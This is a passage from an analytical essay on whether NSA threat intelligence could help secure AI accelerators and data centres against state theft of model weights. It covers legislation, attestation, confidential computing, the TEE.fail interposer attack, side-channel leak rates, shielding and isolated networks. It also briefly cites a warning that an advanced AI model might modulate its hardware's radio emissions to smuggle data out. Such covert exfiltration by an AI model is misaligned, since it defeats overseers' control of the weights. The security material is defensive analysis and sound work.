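A more recent case comes from the Enduring Security Framework, a forum in which the NSA and other departments meet technology and defence companies to discuss threats that no one company can handle. One of its projects dealt with the BIOS, the firmware that starts a personal computer before the operating system loads. An attacker who alters the BIOS can keep access to the machine even after the owner reinstalls all the software, or can stop the machine from starting.

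In 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Google's Eric Schmidt by email that government and industry had spent 18 months securing the BIOS of business computers, according to messages Al Jazeera America published in 2014. Alexander named Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Dell and Microsoft as the main companies involved, and invited Schmidt to a classified briefing about threats to mobile devices. In April 2011 NIST had published guidelines on BIOS protection, which said a computer should accept only authenticated BIOS updates, normally ones with a valid digital signature.

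The only evidence for the threat itself is what officials have said. In December 2013 Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA's defensive side, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the agency had discovered a foreign state's plan to disable computers through the BIOS, and had worked with manufacturers to stop it. The NSA didn't release any malicious code or intercepted plan, and Plunkett didn't name the country.

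The general danger was already known. The CIH virus of 1998 could overwrite a BIOS, and researchers had since shown in public how to infect one. Manufacturers could have justified signed updates from published work alone. The NSA may have helped by adding urgency and getting competitors to act together. Outsiders cannot tell whether it gave manufacturers technical knowledge they lacked. But unlike the secret advice on DES, this advice led to a remedy that anyone could judge on its merits, because signed updates are good practice whether or not the plot was real.

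### The channel for AI companies

Classified knowledge of threats would reach AI companies through the NSA's AI security centre. The centre took its present name after the federal government switched from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). On the centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA promises companies insights drawn from intelligence and "a hacker mindset". It defines the work as protecting training data, models and the process of developing them, and does not mention chips or buildings.

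*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to protect leading models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries. The NSA's AI Security Center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center in the autumn reorganisation.

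Members of Congress have tried to give the centre a more definite task. In June 2025 four members of the House introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft by foreign states. A Senate version, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, followed in November. Neither bill became law on its own. In December 2025 Congress instead enacted a shorter provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), in the intelligence authorisation act for 2026, part of that year's defence act.

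| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified material | Optional annex with detailed methods and intelligence assessments | Optional annex, plus material for briefing service providers | At the NSA director's discretion |
| Unclassified material | General guidelines and best practices | Detailed best practices | At the NSA director's discretion |
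| Consultation of AI developers | Required | Required | Voluntary |
| Study of a government-built AI project | Required | None | None |
| Final report to Congress | After 270 days | After 365 days | No deadline |

Under both bills, companies would mostly have given information to the NSA during consultation, rather than received it. NSA staff would have reviewed companies' security documents, interviewed experts and visited AI development sites. The visits would have helped the agency give relevant advice, but a designer without a clearance would have received only the unclassified part of it. Both bills listed side-channel attacks among the means of theft, and the House bill explicitly mentioned data centres.

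The enacted section has neither of these details, but it does require the NSA to identify vulnerable elements of the AI supply chain, a phrase broad enough to include accelerators. The director must publish guidance but may do so "at unclassified or classified levels", and chooses which companies receive it. On a literal reading, the NSA could meet its duty by giving a classified document to a few selected firms. The law therefore permits the agency to advise chip designers but does not require it to.

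The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate's intelligence committee reported in May 2026, could open a more direct channel. It would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing secret threat information with AI companies. The NSA would brief cleared employees, or rewrite intelligence at a lower classification. One technique is the tear line, a mark in a document below which the text is safe for wider release. The information could concern attacks on the hardware used to train and run models, and sabotage of its supply chain.

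The pilot would be open only to American suppliers of the military or the intelligence agencies. Participants could not share the intelligence outside the scheme unless the NSA agreed. Without that agreement, a chip designer who learned of a weakness in packaging could send a Taiwanese foundry a requirement but could not explain the reason for it. The NSA could not write the requirement through the pilot, because the bill bars the scheme from setting standards, requirements or best practices. Of the five routes, the pilot would provide only the briefing, and the company would have to turn the intelligence into design requirements itself.

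The bill's definition of threat information also leaves out the NSA's own attack techniques. The government has a separate procedure for flaws its agencies find, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence work. The committee wants the NSA to report on whether that process suits flaws in AI systems, partly because the process might produce more notices than makers can handle. Another section of the bill would create a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could examine AI models with the makers' consent, but it makes no similar provision for prototype chips.

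None of this was law by 8 December 2026. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that the House's intelligence committee had approved its own bill in July. On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which includes an intelligence authorisation act, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

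There is demand for such a channel, at least among specialists. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and the paper recommends passing classified intelligence to AI laboratories. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to those laboratories, and several others belong to the same RAND circle that produced the earlier studies.

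The NSA may also want something from the companies in return. News reports in December 2026 said it had asked AI firms to pause or narrow their research on cryptography. The agency did not say whether it had, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it did ask, an AI company that accepts secret advice may end up like IBM in 1974, knowing about a weakness that it can't publish.

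### Judging a case whose evidence is secret

Harris and Harris ask readers to take a good deal on trust, especially in the redacted passages on the $20,000 sabotage attack and on stealing weights through side channels. A writer would redact devastating proof but might also redact a rumour, so the redactions should leave readers about as convinced as before. The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) warns against both cynicism and trust. Critics took official silence about the design as a sign of a trapdoor, when officials were concealing a strength, but officials also defended the short key, a weakness that was in plain view.

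Some classified claims are easier to check from outside than others, particularly those about mathematics or physics. People without clearances eventually discovered differential cryptanalysis for themselves. Similarly, a university laboratory could test whether weights can leak through a power line by measuring how many bits per second escape from a working accelerator, and at what distance. The agencies' advantage on such questions is a head start, because public research will probably confirm a true claim eventually, though perhaps only after several generations of chips have gone on sale.

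If a foreign intelligence service has secretly bought a transformer manufacturer, a company can learn this only from someone with sources, not from laboratory work. On questions like this, agencies are hardest to replace and outsiders are least able to check what the agencies say. The sabotage claim lies somewhere between facts of this kind and those a laboratory can discover. The operators based it on an inspection of one building, so a second team could inspect a similar site, make its own estimate and publish at least the price.

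When evidence has to stay secret, the usual remedy is to have it checked by a reviewer with a clearance and no stake in the answer. The Senate committee did this for DES. Nothing that has come out since contradicts its finding that the NSA did not tamper with the algorithm. But its summary also repeated IBM's view that the key was more than adequate for commercial use. Outside critics already disputed that view, and it turned out to be wrong. The committee could establish what had happened in secret, but its access to secrets gave it no advantage over the critics in judging how much protection customers needed.

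How much proof a builder should demand also depends on what the protection costs. A data-centre owner could reasonably pay for the cheap additions that Harris and Harris's operators had in mind on the basis of a redacted warning. Replacing existing data centres would cost far more, and that decision should wait until someone independent has read the redacted text.

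## What agency advice could change in an AI accelerator

A security agency advising on an accelerator would mostly advise on how to protect model weights as they pass through it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them, calculates with them and exchanges data with other accelerators. The host, which is the server's ordinary processor and its software, starts programs and moves the data. A public draft by Thiergart and colleagues from March 2026 lists what a chip needs at each step to reach SL5. The people they thank include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. To make a difference, an agency would have to add something to this list, which people with agency experience have already helped to write.

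| Step | What an attacker could do | Feature that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator starts | Load altered firmware, or pass off another machine as a protected one | Root of trust and attestation |
| The weights arrive | Read or change them from the host | Memory that the host cannot read |
| The accelerator calculates | Run a program that copies the weights out | A rule that only approved code runs |
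| | Open the package and probe the circuits | Tamper protection |
| | Infer secrets from power use or radio emissions | Leak-resistant circuits and layout |
| Accelerators exchange data | Tap or alter the traffic between them | Encrypted links |

### Proving what the chip is

Before an AI company sends weights to an accelerator, it needs to know that the chip is genuine and runs the right firmware. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how the company's chips prove this through a procedure called attestation. During manufacturing, Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each chip, where no software can read it. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it uses the key to sign a report on its condition. An online Nvidia service compares that report, and a similar one from the host, with a list of known-good values. Once the machine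 passes, the AI company releases the key that decrypts the model.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to reject unsigned firmware even when an attacker fully controls the host. They also want accelerators to verify each other's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

All of this relies on public science, but the signing keys must stay secret. In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that steals such keys from servers with Intel or AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a small device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but SC Media explains that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same encrypted pattern again. The attacker can recognise these repeats and use them to work out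 the keys. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

The attack breaks the host's half of the proof without touching the accelerator. Someone with the stolen keys can then run AI work on an unprotected machine and still pass Nvidia's check, so the AI company would send its model key to the attacker. The attacker needs physical access to a server, but a technician or a dishonest cloud operator has that. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD plan no fix.

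University researchers found this weakness with cheap equipment and published it, so a chip designer can learn from it without a security clearance. An agency might have known of it earlier, which would have helped anyone designing a server in 2022. It could contribute more by advising on whether a foreign service has recruited someone at the factory where the maker writes the keys.

### Keeping the host out

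An attacker using software can reach the accelerator most easily through its host server. The industry's defence is confidential computing, in which the processor sets aside a protected virtual machine that no other software on the server can read, including the cloud operator's.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to its last two generations of chips. The protected virtual machine encrypts the data with a 256-bit key and puts it in a shared area of memory called the "bounce buffer". Anyone on the server can read that area but sees only encrypted data. The accelerator fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory.

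Each message also carries a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the same text is encrypted differently each time. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the attack fails because the count no longer matches. While this mode is active, the accelerator disables its debugging port. It also limits the baseboard management controller, the chip that worried Harris and Harris, to basic information about the card's health.

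Thiergart and colleagues object that the accelerator still depends on the host. Blackwell, Nvidia's 2025 generation, relies on a trusted host processor from Intel or AMD to isolate memory and check code. The AI company sends the model's decryption key to the protected virtual machine on that processor, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection can get the weights before they reach the accelerator.

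An SL5 chip would decrypt the weights itself and control access to its own memory, and the host could not override that control even with full administrative privileges. The chip would have to cut off the host's access before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

According to Nvidia's technical description, the Vera processor in its newest system, Vera Rubin, supports confidential computing, which its predecessor, Grace, did not. Grace is the host processor in Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks, so many of the biggest AI clusters now running lack this protection. Buyers of Vera Rubin no longer have to rely on Intel or AMD for the trusted processor, but they do have to rely on Nvidia for it.

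Other makers have taken similar steps. AMD advertises secure start-up, attestation and encrypted links for its MI350 accelerators. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models on TPUs and relies on protected AMD processors for part of the system. Google's design therefore has the same dependence that Thiergart and colleagues criticise in Nvidia's.

Classified knowledge would add little to this feature. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that already excludes the host from the trusted part of the system. The feature still needs a chip maker willing to change how its accelerators and software work together, and a large customer could press for that as effectively as an agency could.

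An agency could still be useful as an inspector. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct the design before they could test it, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia. A reviewer with the full plans would be able to test the system more thoroughly. But Nvidia could give those plans to a private laboratory under a confidentiality agreement, so this supports outside review in general rather than review by an agency specifically.

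### Encrypted links and what they cost

Leading models are too large for one accelerator, so parts of the weights and intermediate results constantly travel between chips. Someone who taps those connections could read this data. Ordinary encryption would prevent that, and Thiergart and colleagues want it on every chip-to-chip link that handles protected models.

Nvidia has encrypted more of the connections between chips with each generation. On the older Hopper chips, one mode joins eight accelerators but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Nvidia says it removed the encryption "to improve performance". Blackwell encrypts those links for up to eight accelerators. Vera Rubin encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 processors in a rack, according to VentureBeat. But a leading training run uses many racks, so the connections between them need their own protection.

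The best available figures on how confidential computing affects performance come from Nvidia's own test of Blackwell Ultra chips. The company ran a 397-billion-parameter model with and without confidential computing, at two prompt lengths and seven levels of demand.

| Length of prompt | Smallest loss of output | Largest loss of output | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
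| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Only two of the 14 results reach the "98% of performance" that Nvidia advertises, and the average loss is just under 4%. Most of the loss comes from a small delay each time the host sends the accelerator a piece of work, so the loss is proportionally smaller for large pieces than for small ones. For a data centre worth $2 billion, a 4% loss is roughly like leaving $80 million of it idle. A company worried about state theft might well accept that, though one racing a competitor will notice it.

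The test covers only the running of a finished model. Training moves much more data between chips, so it could slow down more. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" across the Vera Rubin rack, but this is a sales claim that has not yet been measured.

Nvidia encrypts links with AES-GCM, a public standard that cryptographers have studied for two decades, so an agency has almost nothing secret to contribute to link encryption. It could check that the maker has implemented the algorithm correctly, or buy enough protected chips to make the feature common.

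### Allowing only approved code

An accelerator has to read the weights to use them, so a malicious program running on it can read them too. Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to check a signature on every program before running it, including the small routines that multiply matrices.

Signatures alone do not stop a compromised host from combining approved routines into a sequence that leaks the weights. Current accelerators have no defence against this. The draft proposes two remedies, a firmware check on the order of routines and larger pre-checked programs, but both are unproven at the scale of a leading model. The draft leaves open whether either can support training, which involves far more varied work than answering prompts.

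This is mainly a mathematical and engineering problem, and published research on program verification seems the most likely source of a solution. An agency's hackers could help by attacking a prototype, because they regularly combine harmless-looking steps into attacks and may think of sequences the designers missed. Neither they nor private testers would need a classified briefing to do this.

### Protecting the chip from physical attack

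Encryption cannot protect the weights during calculation, because the arithmetic circuits need the unencrypted numbers. An attacker with physical access to the chip could try to open the package and read the weights from the circuits or the memory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want tamper protection around every part of the accelerator that holds readable data, including the compute cores and the memory. Existing designs usually concentrate this protection on the root of trust. The chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion.

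Their claim that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from their plans is slightly too strong. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "basic physical attacks" within the scope of Nvidia's protection and "sophisticated" ones outside it. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on a memory connection, which is how TEE.fail works. So a $1,000 attack on the Intel and AMD servers that Nvidia's system depends on defeated a protection that Nvidia had set as a goal. An SL5 attacker with up to $1 billion to spend would have much better tools.

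Tamper protection would also be awkward to run in a large cluster. If each accelerator wrongly detected an intrusion once in a hundred years, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Each could erase a chip's keys in the middle of a training run. The designer has to decide how sensitive to make the sensors based on which attacks are realistic.

Secret knowledge probably matters more here than for any feature discussed so far. The draft leaves each organisation to choose a mechanism based on its own threat assessment, but a company has little information on which to base that assessment. The NSA certifies encryption devices for classified traffic and has reason to know how foreign laboratories take captured equipment apart. It could tell a designer which sensors those laboratories have learned to avoid. It is uncertain how well these lessons would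 apply to accelerators, because an accelerator package is larger and hotter than an encryption device, uses more power, and is surrounded by cooling equipment.

A smaller protected unit, such as a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, might be easier to build. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked this module eighth in importance among possible projects and confidential computing fourth. But the module protects only the weights inside it, and a leading model has to be spread across many accelerators while it runs.

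Someone who alters a chip's circuits at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other feature in the table. Thiergart and colleagues want anti-tamper measures at each stage of production. They also mention the government's Trusted Foundry programme, which accredits chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when they work under government contracts.

### What a side channel can carry

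A side channel usually leaks slowly, so the amount an attacker needs to steal matters a great deal. A model of one terabyte consists of 8 × 10¹² bits. If a channel leaks 1,000 bits a second, copying the whole model takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 250 years.

A 256-bit key, the length that Nvidia's chips use, takes

256 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.26 seconds.

The rate of 1,000 bits a second is an assumption, but the model is about 31 billion times larger than the key, so it would take that many times longer to leak whatever the rate. Designers have good reason to protect the key first, because even a very slow channel could leak it.

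A stolen key is useless without the encrypted weights, which run to terabytes. The attacker still has to copy them, for example from a backup disk or over a network connection with no limit on outgoing data. Nvidia's chips destroy their session keys when the accelerator resets, so a stolen session key decrypts only one session's traffic and is far less useful than the key to the stored model file.

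Harris and Harris suspect that a state could steal the weights themselves this way. The calculation makes that look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. To copy one terabyte in a year, an attacker needs about 250,000 bits a second, which might be possible by listening to many chips at once. If 1,000 accelerators each leaked a different part of the model at 1,000 bits a second, the theft would take about three months instead of 250 years.

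Doing this from outside the building seems extremely hard, because the attacker would have to separate the signals of thousands of similar machines. Sensors hidden in the servers' power supplies would make it easier, but the attacker would also need to get the recordings out. Noise slows the attack further. An accelerator reads the same weights repeatedly, so the attacker can average many measurements, but each repetition takes time.

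Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's radio emissions to send messages out, which could be faster than an accidental leak. A planted program could presumably do the same, so the rule on approved code is also a defence against side channels.

Chip designers can do a lot to protect keys. Cryptographers published the basic method for extracting keys from power measurements in the late 1990s, and companies have sold protected circuits for years. One common defence splits each secret into random pieces, so that the power used at any moment reveals nothing about the whole. This is practical for a small root of trust. Applying it to all the arithmetic in an accelerator would multiply the computation required, so shielding the rack and the room has to provide most of the protection for the weights.

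Nvidia has published little about this kind of leak. The part of Nertney and Mandakolathur's paper about side-channel attacks covers the management controller, the debugging port and the performance counters (circuits that record how hard the chip is working). All three can reveal information, and the protected mode disables or restricts them, but this does not stop signals that leave through the power cable or as radio waves.

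An agency could help most by telling chip designers how good attackers' equipment is. Designers can measure what a chip emits, but not what a foreign intelligence service can pick up from across the street. Without that advice, they can only guess how much protection is enough.

### The NSA's guidance on custom chips

The NSA already advises chip designers in public. It works with military laboratories in the Joint Federated Assurance Center, which helps defence programmes check their hardware. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance for custom chips. A programme chooses its level based on how badly the country would suffer if the system failed or an enemy took control of it.

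| Level | Access the attacker needs | Technology | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One available point, such as a single uncleared American or a foreign-owned supplier | Already public | Up to about 6 person-years |
| 2 | One difficult point, such as a cleared employee or a network cut off from the internet, or several available ones | Not on sale, but low risk to develop | Up to 50 person-years |
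| 3 | Several difficult points | Feasible with investment | A directed national priority |

TSMC, a foreign-owned company, makes most of the leading AI accelerators, so an attacker who works through TSMC is using the easiest kind of access under the NSA's definition. A programme following the guidance would therefore count the factory as exposed even at level 1, though this does not mean TSMC is untrustworthy.

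Another NSA rule supports what Thiergart and colleagues say about the host. A programme may not give a connected component a lower level than any other component with which it shares a trusted relationship. If an accelerator must meet level 3, so must the host it trusts. The designer can either harden the host or design the accelerator not to trust it.

Little in the framework depends on secret intelligence. Even at level 3, the NSA includes any attack that existing research shows to be feasible, whether or not there are reports of an adversary working on it. Level 3 also usually calls for a threat analysis of the particular system, which the agency suggests that programmes get from a government laboratory. Classified knowledge could most easily enter through that analysis. But the service is for defence programmes, so an AI company would probably need the military as a customer to use it.

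In August 2026 the NSA added two reports on application-specific chips, the category that includes accelerators such as Google's TPU. One catalogues threats in 18 categories, from altered design requirements to compromised design software. The other gives recommendations for level 1. The agency based these on "public use cases" and the knowledge of its own and military experts, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

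Some of the advice would be useful to an accelerator designer. In Design & Reuse's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, a writer from PQShield, which sells cryptographic circuits, says designers must verify bought-in circuits independently instead of trusting the supplier, and must check that side-channel protections have survived the final layout. Design software that optimises circuits for size and speed can remove a protective circuit because it appears to do nothing.

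But the guidance fits AI accelerators poorly. Rambus, another seller of chip security, notes that it mainly covers packages with a single piece of silicon, and leaves out firmware and most of confidentiality. Blackwell and Rubin each join two large pieces of silicon, with memory in the same package. Their firmware enforces most of the protections in the SL5 draft, and the theft of weights is mainly a breach of confidentiality. A designer could follow every recommendation and still build an accelerator that lets the host read the model.

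The NSA may fill some of these gaps, since it plans reports on the two higher levels. It has already published advice for the top level, level 3, which covers defending against a national effort. *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the NSA's list of these reports, includes a public level 3 guide for reprogrammable chips from June 2023, which the agency wrote with Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories. This suggests that much of the equivalent advice for accelerators could be public too.

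### Intel's High Assurance Platform switch

In at least one known case, a US government security programme changed a mass-market processor platform. Since the late 2000s, Intel has built a small second computer, the Management Engine, into the chipsets that accompany its processors. It runs its own firmware, has extensive access to the machine and helps companies manage their computers remotely. Critics complained for years that owners could not inspect it or turn it off.

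In August 2017, researchers at the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops the engine soon after the computer starts. A note in Intel's configuration files labelled it "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform was an NSA programme for building secure computers from commercial parts. Intel confirmed it had made the change at the request of computer manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It said it had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

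The government used its buying power to get a change that other customers had requested for years without success. It did not need the processor to be redesigned, and nobody has shown that it had to explain a secret threat. The security argument was already public. A component that runs all the time, has wide access and does nothing the customer needs is a risk, so the customer should be able to turn it off.

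Other buyers did not learn of the switch until outsiders found it. Some small laptop makers, including Purism, then began using it for their customers. An agency that improves a commercial chip may therefore leave other buyers with the old risk unless the maker documents the improvement.

The switch also could not disable the engine completely, because the engine has to run briefly to start the computer. Later in 2017, the same researchers found a flaw in the part that runs before the switch takes effect. An accelerator designer who wanted to go further could provide a fuse that permanently disables remote management and debugging before the chip handles any model weights. The designer would have to plan for the fuse before tapeout and accept that nobody could later use those functions to repair the chip.

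## What agency advice could change in a data centre

An accelerator can protect its own keys, but the safety of the weights depends mostly on the rack, room and building around it. Governments have long built rooms to protect secrets. American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), rooms or buildings that meet the rules of an intelligence directive called ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to apply an adapted version of those rules to AI data centres. But officials wrote the rules mainly for places where people read and discuss secrets, which differ greatly from a hall that draws hundreds of megawatts.

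### From secret rooms to server halls

The SL5 draft borrows the terms "red zone" and "black zone" from SCIFs. Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in a red zone. A black zone, such as a visitors' office, has no such path, even if it is in the same building. Red zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, and their walls muffle speech. Staff leave their phones outside and enter through a mantrap, a lobby with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind a colleague. The company removes or disables any wireless parts in the equipment.

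At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only staff at the company's highest vetting level may enter without an escort, and one of them must escort everyone else, including engineers from the equipment makers. Following these rules in a hall with 100,000 accelerators could take up much of the working day. If one accelerator in 20 needed hands-on attention each year, which is only an assumption, staff would make about 14 visits a day, each occupying two of the company's most trusted people. The company could save labour by leaving failed machines switched off and replacing them in batches, but it would lose some computing power in the meantime.

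ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is in approved safes and within five if it is in the open. Operators can't lock a running accelerator in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. A data centre far from a town would then need guards on site day and night.

Thiergart and colleagues require cables that carry enclave traffic out of a red zone to run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Installing such conduit is manageable between two buildings on one campus but hard to imagine between two cities.

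Some of the rules may not be worth copying. Sound insulation, for example, stops outsiders from overhearing conversations, and few take place in a noisy server hall. Thiergart and colleagues say that ICD 705 may need an update and a supplement for AI data centres. They also let the company choose which rules to apply, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage. An agency that has run SCIFs for decades could tell a builder which rules have stopped real attacks and which a server hall can do without.

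The agency could also act as inspector. Each SCIF has a government accrediting official, and Kimball (2025), in an architecture firm's guide titled *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*, advises builders to involve that official early in planning. But a company needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, before it can get an inspection, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction*. Thiergart and colleagues instead let the company's own security chief approve the building, and they list as an open question whether such approval means much.

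### Shielding a hall that needs power and cooling

A room that meets ICD 705 can still leak radio signals, because the directive often relies on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, as In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains. A stricter NSA specification, number 94-106, requires shielding on all six sides, special doors, and filters on the lines that pass through the shielding. Its target is 100 decibels of signal reduction at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, from the same magazine, compares two real facilities and concludes that an ordinary ICD 705 design would need substantial changes to meet that target. The SL5 draft names the NSA specification for its shielded racks.

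Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which every 10 decibels divides the power by ten:

10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

A shield of 100 decibels therefore lets out one ten-billionth of the power. In open space, radio power falls with the square of distance, so the shield has the same effect as moving the attacker 100,000 times further away. If a receiver could pick up a server's signal from a kilometre away, the shield would reduce that distance to a centimetre. A 50-decibel shield would reduce it to about three metres, which might be enough if the nearest fence is 200 metres away. Two 50-decibel layers, one around the rack and one around the hall, would together give about 100 decibels, provided they don't have the same gaps.

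An enclosure's worst opening limits how well the whole enclosure shields. If a badly fitted door lets through a millionth of the power, the enclosure provides 60 decibels of shielding, however thick its steel. A large data centre needs many openings for cooling because almost all the electricity that enters it has to leave as heat.

Metal honeycomb lets air through a shield. Its tubes are so narrow that radio waves below a certain frequency die out inside them. But removing 300 megawatts of heat with air that warms by 15 degrees Celsius would take roughly 17,000 cubic metres of air a second. At a low speed of 2.5 metres a second, the outgoing air would need about 6,600 square metres of honeycomb, almost the area of a football pitch, and the incoming air would need the same again.

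Water carries heat far better than air. Seven cubic metres of water a second would remove the same heat if the water warmed by 10 degrees. At two metres a second, that flow would need pipes with a total cross-section of less than four square metres in each direction. A shielded hall would therefore circulate its air inside and send the heat out in water. The pipes have to be metal where they cross the shield, and builders have to bond them to it, because a plastic pipe would leave a hole in the shielding.

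Power lines are worse than pipes because any wire that crosses the shield can act as an antenna. Builders fit each line with a filter that passes mains current and blocks higher-frequency signals. At 480 volts, 300 megawatts requires about 360,000 amperes on each of three phases. If each filter handled 1,000 amperes, the hall would need more than 1,000 filters, all of which would have to be tested. Supplying power at a higher voltage would reduce the number but put the transformers inside the shield.

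Filters also cannot hide slow changes in the hall's power draw, which might show an observer when a training run starts and stops. The draft therefore adds power conditioning, equipment that smooths the power draw measurable on the outside line.

Optical fibre is the easiest cable to run through the shield. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so a fibre can pass through a narrow metal tube in the shield without a filter, as long as the builder removes any metal reinforcement from the cable. This prevents an accidental leak, but the fibre still carries data through the shield, so the company has to control what travels along it.

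Most of this is textbook engineering that a company can buy. Secret knowledge matters for deciding how much shielding a particular site needs. For government buildings, a certified TEMPEST specialist assesses the site and may require shielded floors, filters or special doors. Without that advice, a commercial builder has to either pay for 100 decibels of shielding everywhere or guess how much is needed. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also leaves the TEMPEST classification of the red zones undecided.

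### The isolated network

In the draft, the SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so a company could not use it to serve the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an AI laboratory that is close to automating its own research and uses its best model mainly for its own work. To sell access to that model as well, the company would have to keep a copy of the weights in a less protected building, which thieves would target first.

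The weight enclaves sit inside this network, and only the machines that need direct access to the weights belong in them. Staff cannot write and run code interactively there, because only tested and signed programs may run. Experiments written by an AI model run outside the enclave on a confined machine with limited privileges.

The physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave slows legitimate work as well as theft. Suppose each AI agent writes 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token.

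| Limit on outgoing data | Agents whose full output fits | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | About 600 | 3 months |
| 10 megabits per second | About 6,000 | 9 days |
| 100 megabits per second | About 60,000 | 22 hours |

A laboratory that automates its research would probably want many thousands of agents. At that scale, a limit on outgoing data would either slow the agents or be too high to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing what the enclave sends out. It could strip the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before releasing them, or send only the plan of an experiment to weaker models outside. Compressing the text would also help. The draft sets no figure for the limit, but a company can calculate one from the size of its model and how long a theft should take, without an agency's help.

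Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of knowing a secret flaw in each product, the chance of knowing a flaw in both is one in a hundred, provided the products don't share a faulty component. The NSA publishes this "Rule of Two" for protecting classified data with commercial products. It also certifies stronger encryptors, called Type 1, for the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether commercial encryptors are good enough against an SL5 attacker, and would consider Type 1 encryptors if the government cooperated.

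### Training across several sites

The largest unanswered question in the draft is whether a company could still train one model at several sites. Enclaves at different facilities are not allowed to connect directly by network, and anything too large for the outgoing limit has to be moved on encrypted disks.

A daily delivery of 10 terabytes on disk is equivalent to a line of more than 900 megabits a second. The delay is the problem, because the accelerators in an ordinary training run combine their results every few seconds, and a courier might allow one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues say reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks, might tolerate daily exchanges. They call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules.

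They would relax the rule if someone could show that long-distance links are safe. Harris and Harris report that former state hackers consider even private fibre lines between data centres highly vulnerable to established attacks, whose details are not public. Good encryption should defeat an attacker who only copies the light in the fibre, but it would not help against one who exploits the encryptors or the equipment around them. Harris and Harris don't say which kind of attack the hackers meant.

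An agency's advice on paired encryptors could make a bigger difference than its advice on almost any other part of a data centre. If the agency told a company that the encryptors would withstand attack, the company could spread its training over several sites with modest power supplies. If it said they would not, the company would need one enormous site and would have to order the power years ahead.

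### Transformers, controllers and management chips

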